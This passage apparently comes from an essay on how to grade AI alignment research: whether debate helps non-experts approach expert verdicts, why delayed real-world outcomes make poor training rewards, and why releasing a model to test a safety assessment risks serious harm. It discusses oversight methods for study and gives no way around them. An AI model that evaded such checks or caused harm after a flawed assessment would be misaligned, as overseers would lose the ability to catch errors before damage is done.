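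Despite the first problem, breaking up a question helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory this way, but he thinks that experts checking work at their own level have a much easier task. Researchers can test whether debate helps by taking questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and seeing whether debate brings the non-experts closer to the experts' verdicts. Success on these questions may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer.

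### Waiting for results

Some questions are eventually answered. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea. A grader in 1880 that relied on expert opinion would probably have marked down a paper that denied the aether, but one that could wait 25 years would have rewarded it.

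Such rewards are too slow and too rare for most training. GRPO needs several attempts at each of thousands of problems, and a year-long study returns only one result per attempt. It can also be hard to tell which of the year's many decisions led to the result. Waiting is more practical for questions that take days or weeks to answer, such as whether a training method that works on a small model also works on a larger one. Automated researchers could make these delayed results more useful, because their logs include the failed attempts that published papers usually leave out.

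For the most serious alignment questions, waiting to see the outcome could be dangerous. If developers release a model to find out whether their safety assessment was right, they may discover an error only after the model has done serious harm. They can run restricted tests or test weaker models instead, but then they have to judge how well the results apply to the model they want to release, and there is no reference answer for that judgement either.
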